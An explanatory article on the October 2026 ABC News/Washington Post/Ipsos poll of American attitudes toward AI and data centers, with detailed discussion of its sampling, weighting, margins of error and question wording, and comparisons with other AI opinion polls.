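# The October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll on artificial intelligence

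## What the poll is and what it found

The ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026 (the October poll) is a national survey of 2,545 American adults about politics, the economy and artificial intelligence (AI). The polling company Ipsos conducted it from October 9 to 13 in partnership with the broadcaster ABC News and the newspaper The Washington Post. The answers about AI came out on October 21, thirteen days before the November 3 midterm elections for Congress and many state offices. Most of these answers were unfavorable. 57% of respondents called AI bad for society, as ABC News reported in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), and 66% opposed building new data centers, which house the computers that run AI.

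### Sponsors, dates and releases

In its polling standards, ABC News lists all three partners as sponsors of some of its surveys, and only itself and Ipsos as sponsors of others. Ipsos's public affairs division drew the sample, collected the answers and processed the data for the October poll, according to the topline that Ipsos (2026) published. A topline is the pollster's document giving each question's wording and overall results, and readers can use it to check any figure that a news article rounds or paraphrases.

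The respondents belong to KnowledgePanel, a standing group that Ipsos recruits by random sampling and surveys online. ABC News moved its full-length surveys there from telephone interviews in January 2024. People may answer differently on a screen than to a live interviewer, and Ipsos warns that differences from older results may reflect the switch. This is mostly not a problem for the AI results, because ABC News's article on them makes only one comparison over time, on which party people trust to handle AI, and it goes back only to April.

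AI was already political news when the interviews began. Ten days earlier, on September 29, President Donald Trump met several technology leaders at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. Trump has also called warnings about AI a "hoax". ABC News gives this as background to the results, along with warnings from people in the industry who called for steps to slow AI down. It is unknown how much of this reached the respondents or influenced their answers.

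ABC News published the results in parts. The first, *Democrats lead Republicans in House vote choice* (2026), appeared on October 18 and covered the House vote, Trump's approval rating and household costs. Among likely voters, 52% backed the Democratic candidate in their district and 44% the Republican. A record share of adults disapproved of Trump, and 71% called gasoline unaffordable, up from 28% in February, before the war in Iran drove up fuel prices.

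ABC News' *About 6 in 10 Americans are confident the election will be conducted* (2026), published on October 20, covered whether people expected the midterms to be fair and accurate. It reported that 65% of adults were confident the votes would be counted accurately, but seven in ten were not confident that Trump would accept the outcome if the Republicans lost. The AI results came out the next day. ABC's list of previous releases, at the end of the AI article, includes one more item from the same three partners, about public opposition to livestreaming the execution of Nidal Hasan, the Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. That item may be based on the same interviews.

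AI was one subject in a long political questionnaire. The topline starts with questions about whether, how and for whom people would vote in the midterms, followed by one about which party they trusted more on thirteen issues, including AI, inflation, crime, immigration, healthcare, taxes and the situation with Iran. Respondents were also pessimistic in general. In the first release, ABC News reported that 72% thought the country was heading in the wrong direction and that 75% rated the economy negatively. Some respondents probably disapproved of Trump's handling of AI because they disapproved of his handling of most things. Such answers can be sincere without being a judgment of any particular AI policy, so the figure should be interpreted with care.

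### The main results

The figures below come from ABC News, apart from the exact share disapproving of Trump's handling of AI, which comes from The Washington Post.

| Subject of the question | Result among US adults |
|---|---|
| AI's effect on society | 57% bad, 42% good |
| AI's effect on oneself | 50% good, 49% bad |
| Building new data centers in the US | 66% oppose, 30% support |
| Building a new data center in one's own community | 72% oppose |
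| Trump's handling of AI | 67% disapprove, 30% approve |
| Federal regulation of AI | About two-thirds say not enough, 22% say about the right amount |

The two sides of a row can add up to less than 100% because of rounding, or because respondents could skip questions and some questions offered other answers. The sampling error is about plus or minus 2 percentage points for the full sample and nearly 3 for questions that Ipsos asked only half of the respondents.

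The poll found that 57% of adults call AI bad for society, 66% oppose new data centers, and 72% oppose one in their own community. Allowing for sampling error, roughly 9% of adults or more (66 − 57) therefore oppose new data centers without calling AI bad for society, and roughly 15% or more (72 − 57) oppose one in their own community without calling AI bad. The shares would be this low only if everyone who called AI bad for society also opposed data centers. Some of those people must be willing to put up with data centers, so the real shares are almost certainly larger.

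About two-thirds of adults say the federal government is not doing enough to regulate AI. That is larger than the share who call AI bad for society, so at least about a tenth of adults want more regulation but do not call AI bad for society. A campaign that treats every supporter of regulation as an opponent of AI would overcount the opponents.

Respondents viewed AI more favorably when asked about its effect on their own lives. They split about evenly on that question, with 50% calling AI good for them and 49% calling it bad.

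ABC's article also covers what people expect from the growth of AI. Ipsos asked them to rate the risk of various harms and the chance of various benefits. The most widespread fear was of AI hacking secure computer systems, which 73% called a high risk. Only 34% saw a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier, the highest share for any benefit.

The Washington Post's own article on the poll, published on October 21, focused on Trump, while ABC News's headline put society and data centers first. The poll covered both subjects and neither emphasis misstates the data, but someone who read only ABC's headline or only The Post's article could think the poll was just about technology or just about Trump. 720 The Voice's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026), a Georgia radio station's summary of the survey, credits The Post with the figure of 67% disapproving of how Trump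 handles AI, which is more exact than ABC News's "two-thirds".

### What a data center is and why companies are building so many

A data center is a building full of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. The computers store information and do calculations for people elsewhere. Email, online banking and video streaming have depended on data centers since long before the current AI boom.

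Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) write in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI*, an Associated Press report, that the United States has thousands of data centers. Many are smaller, conventional centers of a kind that has existed for decades, while the new "hyperscale" centers are larger and provide the extra processing that AI needs. Virginia and Texas have the most in operation, and California, Ohio and New York also have many. Citing a Pew Research Center analysis, Ramakrishnan and Sanders add that 87% of existing data centers are in urban areas but most new ones are planned for rural areas. The argument over data centers is therefore moving to places that have had few of them.

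AI companies need data centers to train models and to run them. In training, a developer runs vast amounts of text and other material through a model and repeatedly adjusts its internal settings to improve its output. For a large model, this takes thousands of specialized chips and lasts weeks or months. Once the model is finished, every user request requires new computation, so companies need more computers as the number of users grows and their tasks get longer. Competitors are also building data centers, and a company that runs short of computing power has to train smaller models or turn customers away.

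In March, Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) put the combined spending plans of Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft at $650 billion, in a passage about the money going into AI. Much of what such companies invest goes to data centers and the chips inside them.

The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports on a separate Quinnipiac University poll from March, in which opponents of nearby data centers mainly cited electricity costs, water use and noise. In the October poll, 57% of adults called home energy and utility costs unaffordable, up from 45% in February, though that result does not link the rise to data centers.

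Supporters of building data centers cite benefits to the whole country. Trump has argued that the centers can enrich communities and help the United States beat China in AI, ABC News reports. Ramakrishnan and Sanders spoke to a 30-year-old Republican from Arlington, Virginia, who valued the computing power for keeping the country competitive but worried about how much electricity the centers use. Someone with such mixed views has to choose one side when a question offers only "support" or "oppose."

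### What was at stake in the midterms

Midterms fall halfway through a president's four-year term. The president is not on the ballot, but the result determines how much of the president's program can pass. On November 3, 2026, voters elected all 435 members of the House of Representatives, about a third of the 100 senators, and governors in 36 states. Trump's Republican Party held both chambers of Congress before the election. A Democratic majority in either chamber could block Republican bills and investigate the administration, and a majority in the Senate could also refuse to confirm Trump's nominees.

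Ipsos asked respondents whether they preferred Democratic control of the next Congress "to act as a check on Trump" or Republican control "to support Trump's agenda". Democratic control was preferred by 59% and Republican control by 35%. Another survey that month raised Democrats' hopes of taking both chambers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Poll shows support for Republicans falling ahead of midterms*.

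Ipsos measured the 52% to 44% lead in the House vote by asking people nationwide which party's candidate they would back in their own district. A party can lead in that national total and still not win a majority of seats if its voters are concentrated in districts it would win anyway. ABC News nevertheless calls the question a useful barometer, citing two precedents. Democrats led by 11 points among registered voters in the fall of 2018 and won the House. In the fall of 2022, registered voters split almost evenly, and Republicans won it. In October 2026, the Democratic lead among registered voters was 8 points, up from 3 in July.

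The elections mattered for AI at more than one level of government. Congress can write national rules, and ABC News notes that lawmakers had been weighing what to do, if anything, after the warnings from technology leaders. Winning Congress would not by itself have let the Democrats regulate AI as they liked, since a bill needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Towns, counties and states largely control permits and land use for data centers, so a voter who wanted to stop a particular one had more to gain from state and local races than from federal ones.

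The Star reports that by March, AI billionaires including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had put tens of millions of dollars into electing AI-friendly candidates and lobbying for light regulation.

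## Checking the sample and the margin of error

Ipsos surveyed 2,545 people to estimate the views of about 270 million American adults. A sample that small can work if Ipsos chooses the people at random, because the size of the population has little effect on the precision. A random sample of 2,545 people would be about as precise for Ohio as for the whole United States.

### From the address list to the interview

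To recruit people for KnowledgePanel, Ipsos samples addresses at random from the US Postal Service's Delivery Sequence File, a list of the places where mail carriers deliver (ABC News, 2026, *ABC News' polling methodology and standards*). Nearly every home has an address, so this reaches people who have no landline or never answer calls from strangers. People can't volunteer for the panel.

An online panel would normally miss homes without internet, so Ipsos gives them a tablet and a free connection. This is more important for a poll about AI than for most polls, because people who live offline have probably used AI less and may see it differently. (Once they have the tablet, of course, they are no longer entirely offline.)

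Ipsos then draws a separate sample from the panel for each survey. It first compares the whole panel with the adult population on sex, age, race, education, income, region, 2024 vote and several other traits. Panelists from underrepresented groups get a larger selection weight, which gives them a better chance of being invited. If renters were 30% of adults but only 15% of the panel, for example, each renter would get about twice the usual chance. This method, called probability-proportional-to-size sampling, brings the sample close to the population before anyone answers a question.

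The people selected get a one-time login and answer in English or Spanish, usually earning points worth $1 or $2. Those who don't respond get an email reminder, and those who are harder to reach get a second. For the April 2026 survey, for example, Ipsos invited 3,860 panelists and ended up with 2,560 interviews, or about two-thirds (ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, 2026, topline). It removed 75 people who skipped at least half of their questions or finished among the fastest 1%, since such answers are often careless.

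The two-thirds figure overstates participation because it leaves out the households that Ipsos invited to join the panel but that never did. Those households normally far outnumber the ones that join.

October's method appears to match April's. The opening notes of the two toplines are nearly identical, with the same panel, division of work and three margins of error. Ipsos describes one additional step in October, assigning every registered voter a probability of voting to produce the results for likely voters. The AI results cover all adults, so this step doesn't affect them. The invitation counts above and the weighting figures below are from April, and October's will differ slightly.

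### How Ipsos weights the answers

Some people answer surveys more readily than others, so even a well-drawn sample has somewhat too many people from some groups and too few from others. Weighting corrects for this by counting some respondents as slightly more than one person and others as slightly less. The April topline lists each group's share of the sample before and after weighting. The last column below is the group's share of the population divided by its share of respondents, which is roughly how much each member would count if Ipsos adjusted for that trait alone.

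| Group | Share of April respondents | Share of US adults | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men aged 18 to 29 | 7.3% | 10.1% | 1.38 |
| Women aged 60 and over | 19.6% | 16.7% | 0.85 |
| Hispanic adults | 15.0% | 18.4% | 1.23 |
| Did not vote in 2024, or refused to say | 33.8% | 40.9% | 1.21 |
| Democrats | 29.0% | 27.9% | 0.96 |
| Republicans | 29.8% | 30.1% | 1.01 |

Ipsos has to match all these traits at once, but correcting one disturbs the others. It therefore adjusts for age and sex, then race, then education and so on, and repeats the cycle until every trait fits. This procedure is called iterative proportional fitting, or raking.

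Most of the targets come from Census Bureau surveys, and the target for the 2024 vote comes from certified results. The target for party identification is weaker because it is itself an estimate, based on a 2025 Pew Research Center survey that Ipsos updated using changes among its own panelists.

An error in the party target would barely change the main AI result. In the poll, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society, so a target with two points too many Democrats and two points too few Republicans would make the national figure only about 0.3 points too high. Age weighting also has little effect. Adults under 30 made up 15% of April's respondents but are 20% of all adults. In October, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, which implies about 55% of older adults did. Leaving young adults at 15% of the sample would have lowered the national result from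 57% to about 56.5%.

Weighting can't fix differences within a group. If young men who join an online panel like technology more than young men who refuse, counting each one who joins 1.38 times would repeat the error. People who distrust computers are plausibly less willing to join, in which case the poll would understate hostility to AI. The weighting table can't be used to check this, because it contains no measure of how people feel about technology.

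### Panels that people join themselves

Many online polls use opt-in panels, whose members sign up on their own, often after seeing an advertisement or an offer of rewards. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers*, for example, uses a vendor's opt-in panel. The pollster checked respondents against a voter file, took care to match the makeup of registered voters, and reported a margin of error of 3.1 points.

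That margin doesn't have the same basis as Ipsos's. The formula for a margin of error assumes that the pollster knows each person's chance of selection, and nobody knows the chance that a given American signs up for an opt-in panel. Narrative Strategies (2026) acknowledges in its survey notes that a traditional margin "does not strictly apply" and gives 3.0 points as a comparable estimate.

An opt-in poll can still be accurate if its weighting accounts for how volunteers differ from everyone else, but readers usually can't tell whether it does. ABC News doesn't accept polls based entirely on opt-in samples, though it may report a poll that combines opt-in respondents with a random sample and makes suitable adjustments.

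### The margin of error and the design effect

The margin of error covers the luck of the draw. If Ipsos repeated the survey many times with fresh random samples, about 95 in 100 results would fall within the margin of the figure it would get by questioning every adult in the same way. ABC News gives the standard formula, where *n* is the number of people who answered:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 / *n*)

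In percentage points, this is 98 divided by the square root of *n*. The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, which assumes opinion is evenly split, the case with the most uncertainty. For a result of 13%, the true margin would be about a third smaller.

For all 2,545 respondents, the formula gives 98 / 50.4, or 1.9 points, and Ipsos reports 2 points. For a half sample of 1,271, it gives 98 / 35.7, or 2.75 points, and Ipsos reports 2.8. The small differences come from the design effect, which accounts for the precision a survey loses through its sample design and weighting.

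Unequal weights make a poll less precise because the result depends more heavily on fewer people. Suppose that 500 respondents count as 1.5 people each and another 500 count as 0.5. A common approximation, from the statistician Leslie Kish, divides the average of the squared weights, which is (2.25 + 0.25) / 2 = 1.25, by the square of the average weight, which is 1. The result is 1.25, so the 1,000 respondents are only as informative as 1,000 / 1.25 = 800 equally weighted ones.

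In April the design effect was 1.07. Weighting multiplies the margin of error by the square root of the design effect, so it made April's margins only about 3% larger (a factor of 1.034). With the same factor, October's margins would be 2.01 points for the full sample and 2.84 for a half sample. These round to the figures Ipsos states, so October's design effect can't have been much larger than April's.

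Other surveys lose more precision to weighting. AP-NORC (2026), a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, questioned 2,596 adults in April and stated a margin of 2.6 points. The simple formula gives 1.9, so the design effect must have been about 1.8. By this measure, the October poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of 2,380 people, and AP-NORC's as one of about 1,400, although AP-NORC had more respondents. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults, reports a design effect of 1.68. Pollsters calculate design effects in different ways, so small differences mean little. Ipsos's is probably low because it selects panelists to match the population, which leaves less for the weights to correct, but a low design effect isn't evidence that a sample is unbiased.

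### Margins on leads and on smaller groups

The stated margin applies to one percentage at a time. A lead is less certain, because respondents who move out of "bad" mostly move into "good": if chance makes one share a point too high, it usually makes the other about a point too low. For two answers with shares *a* and *b*, the margin on the lead is

1.96 × √((*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²) / *n*)

In the poll, 57% answered "bad" and 42% "good", a lead of 15 points. If Ipsos asked all 2,545 people, the margin of error on that lead is 3.8 points, or about 4 with the design effect, so the lead is between about 11 and 19 points. If only half the sample answered, the margin would be 5.6 points and the lead would still be clear.

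Doubling the stated margin of error gives a close enough margin for a lead when two answers take nearly all the responses, but the result is too large when many people choose something else. On the question of which party people trust to handle AI, 26% chose the Democrats and 19% the Republicans. Doubling 2.8 gives a margin of 5.6 points for the lead, while the formula gives 3.8. The Democrats' 7-point lead is larger than both.

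Smaller groups have wider margins of error. The October crosstabs (Washington Post-ABC News-Ipsos, 2026), which are tables of results by group, list a margin for each group. The numbers of people below are estimates calculated from those margins using a design effect of 1.07. The last column shows the margin for questions that only half of the respondents answered, which is the stated margin multiplied by 1.41, the square root of two.

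| Group | Stated margin | Approximate number of people | Margin on a half-sample question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 3.6 | 790 | 5.1 |
| Republicans | 3.6 | 790 | 5.1 |
| Independents and others | 3.2 | 1,000 | 4.5 |
| MAGA Republicans | 4.6 | 490 | 6.5 |
| Other Republicans | 6.1 | 280 | 8.6 |
| Adults aged 18 to 29 | 5.0 | 410 | 7.1 |
| Suburban residents | 3.0 | 1,140 | 4.2 |
| Rural residents | 4.4 | 530 | 6.2 |

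ABC News analyzes groups as small as about 100 people, for whom the margin is about 10 points.

Among Republicans, 51% said AI is good for society and 47% said it is bad. The margin of error on that 4-point lead is about 7 points, so the result is consistent with anything from a 3-point lead for "bad" to an 11-point lead for "good". Ipsos surveyed about 790 Republicans. To distinguish a 4-point lead from a tie, it would have needed about 2,350, nearly the size of the whole sample, even without any loss of precision from weighting. It is therefore fair to say that Republicans are divided, but not that most of them think AI is good for society.

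The margin of error for the difference between two separate groups is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For Democrats and Republicans, this is √(3.6² + 3.6²), or 5.1 points, far less than the 16-point gap between them on whether AI is bad for society. The same formula works for comparing two polls.

### Which AI questions went to half samples

Pollsters use half samples to fit more questions into a survey without making it longer for anyone. In October, Ipsos asked a random half of the respondents which party they trusted on AI, the cost of living, corruption, healthcare and taxes. It asked the other half about inflation, crime, education, Iran, transgender issues, and Israel and Gaza. It asked everyone about the economy and immigration. No respondent was asked about both AI and crime, so nobody can use the poll to calculate how many Americans trust the Democrats on both.

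For the other AI questions, ABC News says only that "several questions" went to 1,271 to 1,274 adults, without naming them. The April topline labels such questions "half sample," and readers can check October's for the same label. If they can't tell whether a question has the label, 2.8 points is the safer margin.

It can change a conclusion. ABC News reports that 78% of rural residents and 72% of suburban residents oppose a new data center in their community. The margin on that 6-point difference is about 5.3 points if Ipsos asked everyone and 7.5 if it asked half. The first would suggest a real difference between rural and suburban America, while the second would leave it within the range of chance. (Margins shrink somewhat for results this far from 50%, but not enough to alter the comparison.)

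### Question wording and order

The margin of error does not reflect how well a question is written. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* (2026) describes an experiment by the polling company YouGov on a government website offering drug discounts. Half of the respondents read that the site was called TrumpRx.gov, and 41% approved. The other half read the same description without the name, and 57% approved. Including the name lowered approval by 16 points, several times the sampling error in a typical national poll.

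Anyone quoting the October poll should check the question wording. ABC News's article paraphrases the AI questions, quoting only answer options such as "extremely" and "high risk". It doesn't give the exact wording of the questions on society or data centers, and readers can't reliably reconstruct it from the headline. The topline quotes the question on the parties, which asks which one people "trust to do a better job handling" each issue.

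Question order can also influence answers. Someone who has just thought about AI eliminating jobs may give a gloomier answer about its effect on society than someone who is asked about society first. The topline numbers the questions in the order respondents saw them, but the ABC News article may not follow that order.

Ipsos randomized the order of the issues in its questions on party trust and varied which party came first. This spreads the advantage of coming first across the options, but it can't remove the influence of earlier questions that everyone answered.

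### Forced choice and middle answers

The question about society was almost certainly a forced choice, meaning it offered no middle answer and no "not sure". Its two sides add up to 99%, which leaves room for a few people who skipped it but not for a middle answer that many people chose.

In a hypothetical poll, a pollster asks 100 people whether a new stadium would be good or bad for their town. Forty are convinced it would be bad, 25 are convinced it would be good, and 35 have no firm view. With only those two options, 20 of the undecided choose "bad" and 15 choose "good", so the result is 60% bad and 40% good. If the pollster adds "neither good nor bad" and all 35 choose it, the result is 40% bad and 25% good, and "bad" no longer has a majority even though nobody has changed their mind.

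Real questions about AI show much the same effect. When Napolitan News Service (2025) asked registered voters whether AI programs were good or bad for America, 20% chose "neither" or "not sure". The contrast is larger on party trust. In April, Fox News' *Meta's $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce* (2026) reported that 51% of registered voters thought the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% the Republicans. When Washington Post-ABC News-Ipsos (2026) asked adults about trust that same month and offered "both equally" and "neither" as answers, only 19% chose the Democrats and 18% the Republicans. The questions and populations differed somewhat, but most of the gap must come from the extra options, which 62% of adults chose.

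A forced choice shows which way people lean, including those who hardly care, while a middle answer separates out many of the people without a firm opinion. The 57% who called AI bad for society and the 42% who called it good therefore both include an unknown number who might have chosen "neither" if it had been offered. If a poll with a middle answer gets different figures, the difference in format alone may explain the gap.

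### Telephone and online polls

In the telephone surveys that ABC News ran until January 2024, interviewers didn't offer "no opinion" on many questions, but people could volunteer it. Online, respondents who see only "approve" and "disapprove" can avoid choosing only by skipping the question, and few do. In July 2019, 42% approved of how Trump was handling taxes, 49% disapproved and 9% had no opinion. In the April 2026 survey, 38% approved, 61% disapproved and only 1% skipped.

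Disapproval rose by 12 points, while the share giving neither answer fell by 8. Some of that rise probably comes from people who would have told a telephone interviewer they had no opinion, though the figures can't show how many. People may also be more willing to give a harsh or embarrassing answer online than to a telephone interviewer. Both effects are reasons not to compare the AI results directly with older telephone polls.

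## Reading the main result: society and oneself

People could also tell Ipsos how strongly they felt about AI's effect on society and on themselves. ABC News reports that 17% called AI "extremely" bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. Asked about its effect on themselves, 15% called it extremely bad and 3% extremely good. The rest of the people in the good and bad totals chose a milder answer.

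| Answer | For society | For oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad | 17% | 15% |
| Bad, but not extremely | 40% | 34% |
| Good, but not extremely | 40% | 47% |
| Extremely good | 2% | 3% |

On the question about society, the milder "good" and "bad" answers each drew 40%, within a point of rounding. The 15-point lead for "bad" comes entirely from the strongest answers, with 17% choosing the "bad" one and 2% the "good" one. Only three in ten of the people who called AI bad for society (17 / 57) chose the strongest answer, so it would be wrong to describe 57% of Americans as deeply hostile.

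On the personal question, the milder answers favor AI by 47% to 34%, but the strong critics bring the totals close to a tie. The share answering "bad" is 8 points lower than on the society question, which is more than chance would produce. Even if Ipsos put each question to a different half of the sample, the margin of error on that difference would be only about 4 points.

### Age and party

People under 30 were the most likely to call AI bad for society, at 65%, compared with 59% of those aged 30 to 39 and 53% of those 40 and over. The 12-point difference between the youngest and oldest groups is unlikely to be chance, since its margin of error is about 6 points, or 8 if only half the sample answered. The 6-point difference between the under-30s and people in their thirties could be chance, because each group has only around 400 members and the margin of error on the difference is about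 7 points.

By party, 63% of Democrats, 58% of independents and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society. Republicans were divided about society, but 57% said AI was good for them personally, while 55% of Democrats said it was bad for them and independents split 50% good to 49% bad. The Democratic majority on the personal question is less secure than the Republican one. It stays just above half after subtracting the full-sample margin of error of 3.6 points, but not the half-sample margin of 5.1.

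People in all three groups rated AI better for themselves than for society, by 6 to 9 points, so partisanship doesn't explain the gap between the two questions.

The gap between the parties is recent. In a Pew survey from June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, including independents who lean toward each party, were more concerned than excited about AI. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), a repost of Pew's analysis, reports that Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats since 2021. By September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

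Those are different questions, so they can't show how far each party moved. A repeated question is better evidence. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that this worry rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026 and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Trump's enthusiasm for AI is a likely reason for the split, though none of these surveys tests this.

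### How many people say both

If 57% of adults say AI is bad for society and 50% say it is good for themselves, between 7% and 50% must say both. The minimum is 7% because the two shares add up to 107%, and the maximum is 50% because that is the size of the smaller group. The totals therefore don't show that half the country thinks AI is bad for society but good for them.

The true figure is probably in the lower half of that range. Call *x* the share who say AI is bad for society and good for themselves, and *y* the share who say the reverse. People who answered "bad" twice count in both "bad" totals, so they cancel out when one total is subtracted from the other. Ignoring the few who skipped a question:

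*x* − *y* = 57 − 49 = 8

If 5% of adults think AI is good for society but bad for them (an illustrator losing work to it, for example), then 13% think it is bad for society but good for them. If the first group is 10%, the second is 18%. For the second group to reach 50%, the first would have to be 42%, so everyone who calls AI good for society would also have to call it bad for themselves.

If the two answers were unrelated, *x* would be 57% × 50%, or about 28%. But people who like AI in one respect probably tend to like it in the other, which would make *x* smaller. A reasonable guess is between 8% and 28%. Ipsos could calculate the exact share by tabulating one answer against the other, but only if the same people answered both questions.

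### Why society gets the worse rating

People often expect better for themselves than for others. In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 life events with their classmates' chances. The students rated themselves more likely than average to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones. In 1984 Tom Tyler and Fay Cook argued for a different explanation, that news reports raise people's estimates of a danger to society more than their estimates of the danger to themselves.

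If optimism about oneself were the main cause, more people should expect good effects on their own lives than on society. The evidence is mixed. In the February survey behind Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 16% expected AI to have a positive impact on society over the next 20 years and 40% expected a negative one. When asked about the impact on themselves, 23% expected it to be positive and 31% negative.

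YouGov (2026), which surveyed 1,099 adult citizens from March 31 to April 2, found no such rise. The same share, 31%, expected positive effects on society and on their own lives. The negative share fell from 46% for society to 28% for their own lives. Most of that drop was offset by increases in "neither positive nor negative", from 17% to 28%, and "not sure", from 8% to 12%.

Many people apparently rate AI's effect on themselves less harshly than its effect on society because they expect it to affect them less. On two other questions in the survey, 61% thought AI would affect society a lot, but only 19% thought it would affect their own lives a lot. Some of that difference may be wishful thinking, but not all of it, since about a fifth of the respondents were retired and had no job to lose to AI.

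An October 2025 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) is another reason to doubt that optimism is the whole explanation. In it, 48.6% of adults called AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% said the same for the average American. Neither question asked about the respondents themselves, so optimism about their own lives can't explain the difference. Perhaps "society" brings to mind things that no individual owns, such as elections or computer networks.

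The news explanation is plausible, but this poll did not test it. Most people use AI as a tool that answers their questions and hear about its dangers in the news. A Fox News poll of voters from November 2025 is consistent with this explanation. Balara (2025), in *How do voters feel about AI?*, reports that 50% called AI a good thing in day-to-day life and 37% called it good for society in general.

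People can give these answers without being mistaken. A student can save hours with a chatbot and still think chatbots are bad for education.

The October poll's personal question offered no middle answer, so people who expect AI to make little difference to them had to pick a side, and some will have picked "good" because they had no complaint. About 40% of YouGov's respondents took no side on their own lives, compared with 25% on society. The October poll's 50% to 49% split on the personal question is therefore probably less firm than its result on society.

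### Polls that ask differently

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys with different wordings and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them. The gap varies a great deal, and much of that variation depends on which answers respondents could choose.

Pew Research Center (2026) asked adults in June whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), from research with Bentley University, reports whether people think AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, includes a similar question about people's day-to-day lives but offers no middle answer. Navigator Research's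 *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reports whether people view AI favorably or unfavorably.

The last column below leaves out everyone who took no side and gives the negative share of the rest.

| Survey | Dates and sample | Negative | Positive | No side taken | Negative among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October poll, society | October 9–13, 2,545 adults | 57% | 42% | 1% | 58% |
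| Navigator Research, overall view | October 1–5 | 45% | 46% | 9% | 49% |
| Quinnipiac University, day-to-day life | Published September 30, adults | 53% | 34% | 13% | 61% |
| Pew Research Center, concerned or excited | June 22–28, 3,488 adults | 52% | 9% | 38% | 85% |
| YouGov, effects on society | March 31–April 2, 1,099 adult citizens | 46% | 31% | 25% | 60% |
| Pew Research Center, impact on society | February 17–23, adults | 40% | 16% | 44% | 71% |
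| Gallup, harm or good | 2026, adults | 39% | 9% | 52% | 81% |

The middle answer can explain essentially all of the gap between YouGov and the October poll. YouGov's negative share is 11 points lower, but among people who took a side, the two polls' negative shares are 2 points apart, well within sampling error.

YouGov's *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026) asked almost the same question again on November 5, two days after the midterms. Its result is more fairly compared with YouGov's own spring figures of 46% negative and 31% positive than with the October poll's 57%.

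Gallup's result is also compatible with the October poll, but only if its middle group, the people who see equal harm and good in AI, leans toward AI. To match the October figures, 18 of that group's 52 points would have to move to "bad" and 33 to "good". That is possible, since people who hold this view can't be very hostile to AI.

The same exercise with Pew's June question would move 5 points to "bad" and 33 to "good", and such an uneven split is hard to believe of people who are equally concerned and excited. More likely, some of the 52% who are mainly concerned would still call AI good for society, since people can worry about something and still be glad to have it. Views on the speed of development are a separate matter. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) covers an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of adults said AI is developing too fast.

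Navigator's result is harder to reconcile. Only 9% took no side, so even if all of them had chosen "unfavorable", the unfavorable total would be 54%. Part of the difference may come from Navigator's vaguer question. People asked for an overall view may think of the chatbot they use as much as of society, and Navigator's even split resembles the answers to the October poll's personal question.

The sample could also matter. In Navigator's October survey, 56% of respondents used AI at least weekly, compared with 37% in YouGov's spring survey. Navigator probably used an opt-in panel, as it did in December 2025, and people who join such panels may be keener on technology. But YouGov's panel is also opt-in, and its figures agree with Ipsos's, so opt-in recruitment alone can't explain why Navigator's results differ from Ipsos's.

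Navigator also found that net favorability toward AI rose by 10 points in a month, from a September split of 42% favorable and 51% unfavorable. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on that change is at least 8 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. Net favorability rose by 16 points among Republicans, from 47% favorable and 48% unfavorable to 54% and 39%, and by 22 points among men aged 55 and over.

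The October interviews began two days after Trump's meeting with technology leaders, which may have reassured his supporters. September may also have been an unusually bad month, since AI leaders were calling for a slowdown. Republicans had been at 55% and 38% in December 2025, so by October they were roughly back where they started. Among all respondents, 49% were favorable in Navigator Research's December survey, 3 points more than in October.

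### Whether opinion has worsened since 2025

With no earlier results for either question, the October poll can't show a trend, but four other series repeat the same question.

| Negative answer | 2023 | 2025 | Most recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 52% | 50% (June) | 52% (June 2026) |
| More harm than good (Gallup) | 40% | 31% | 39% (2026) |
| More harm in day-to-day life (Quinnipiac University) | not in the series | 44% (April) | 53% (September 2026) |
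| Bad for America (Napolitan News Service) | 34% | 28% (July) | 40% (December 2025) |

Three of the four rose by 8 points or more after the first 2025 reading. Pew's rose by 2 points, which could be chance, since its margin of error was 1.8 points in 2026 and presumably similar in 2025. Pew's large increase came much earlier, when concern rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following summer.

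These results can all be right. Someone who was already more concerned than excited about AI in 2025 may since have decided that it does more harm than good. That person would change their answer to Gallup's question but not to Pew's.

Gallup's figure is back where it was in 2023, and the mild result in 2025 looks like the exception. Napolitan's balance of good over bad was 1 point in June 2023, 20 points in July 2025 and 1 point again in December 2025. A chart that begins in 2025 would make this return to 2023 levels look like a new collapse.

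Some of the change came from people making up their minds. In Quinnipiac University (2026), the share answering "more harm" rose 11 points, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, while the share answering "more good" fell 4 points and the share with no opinion fell 7.

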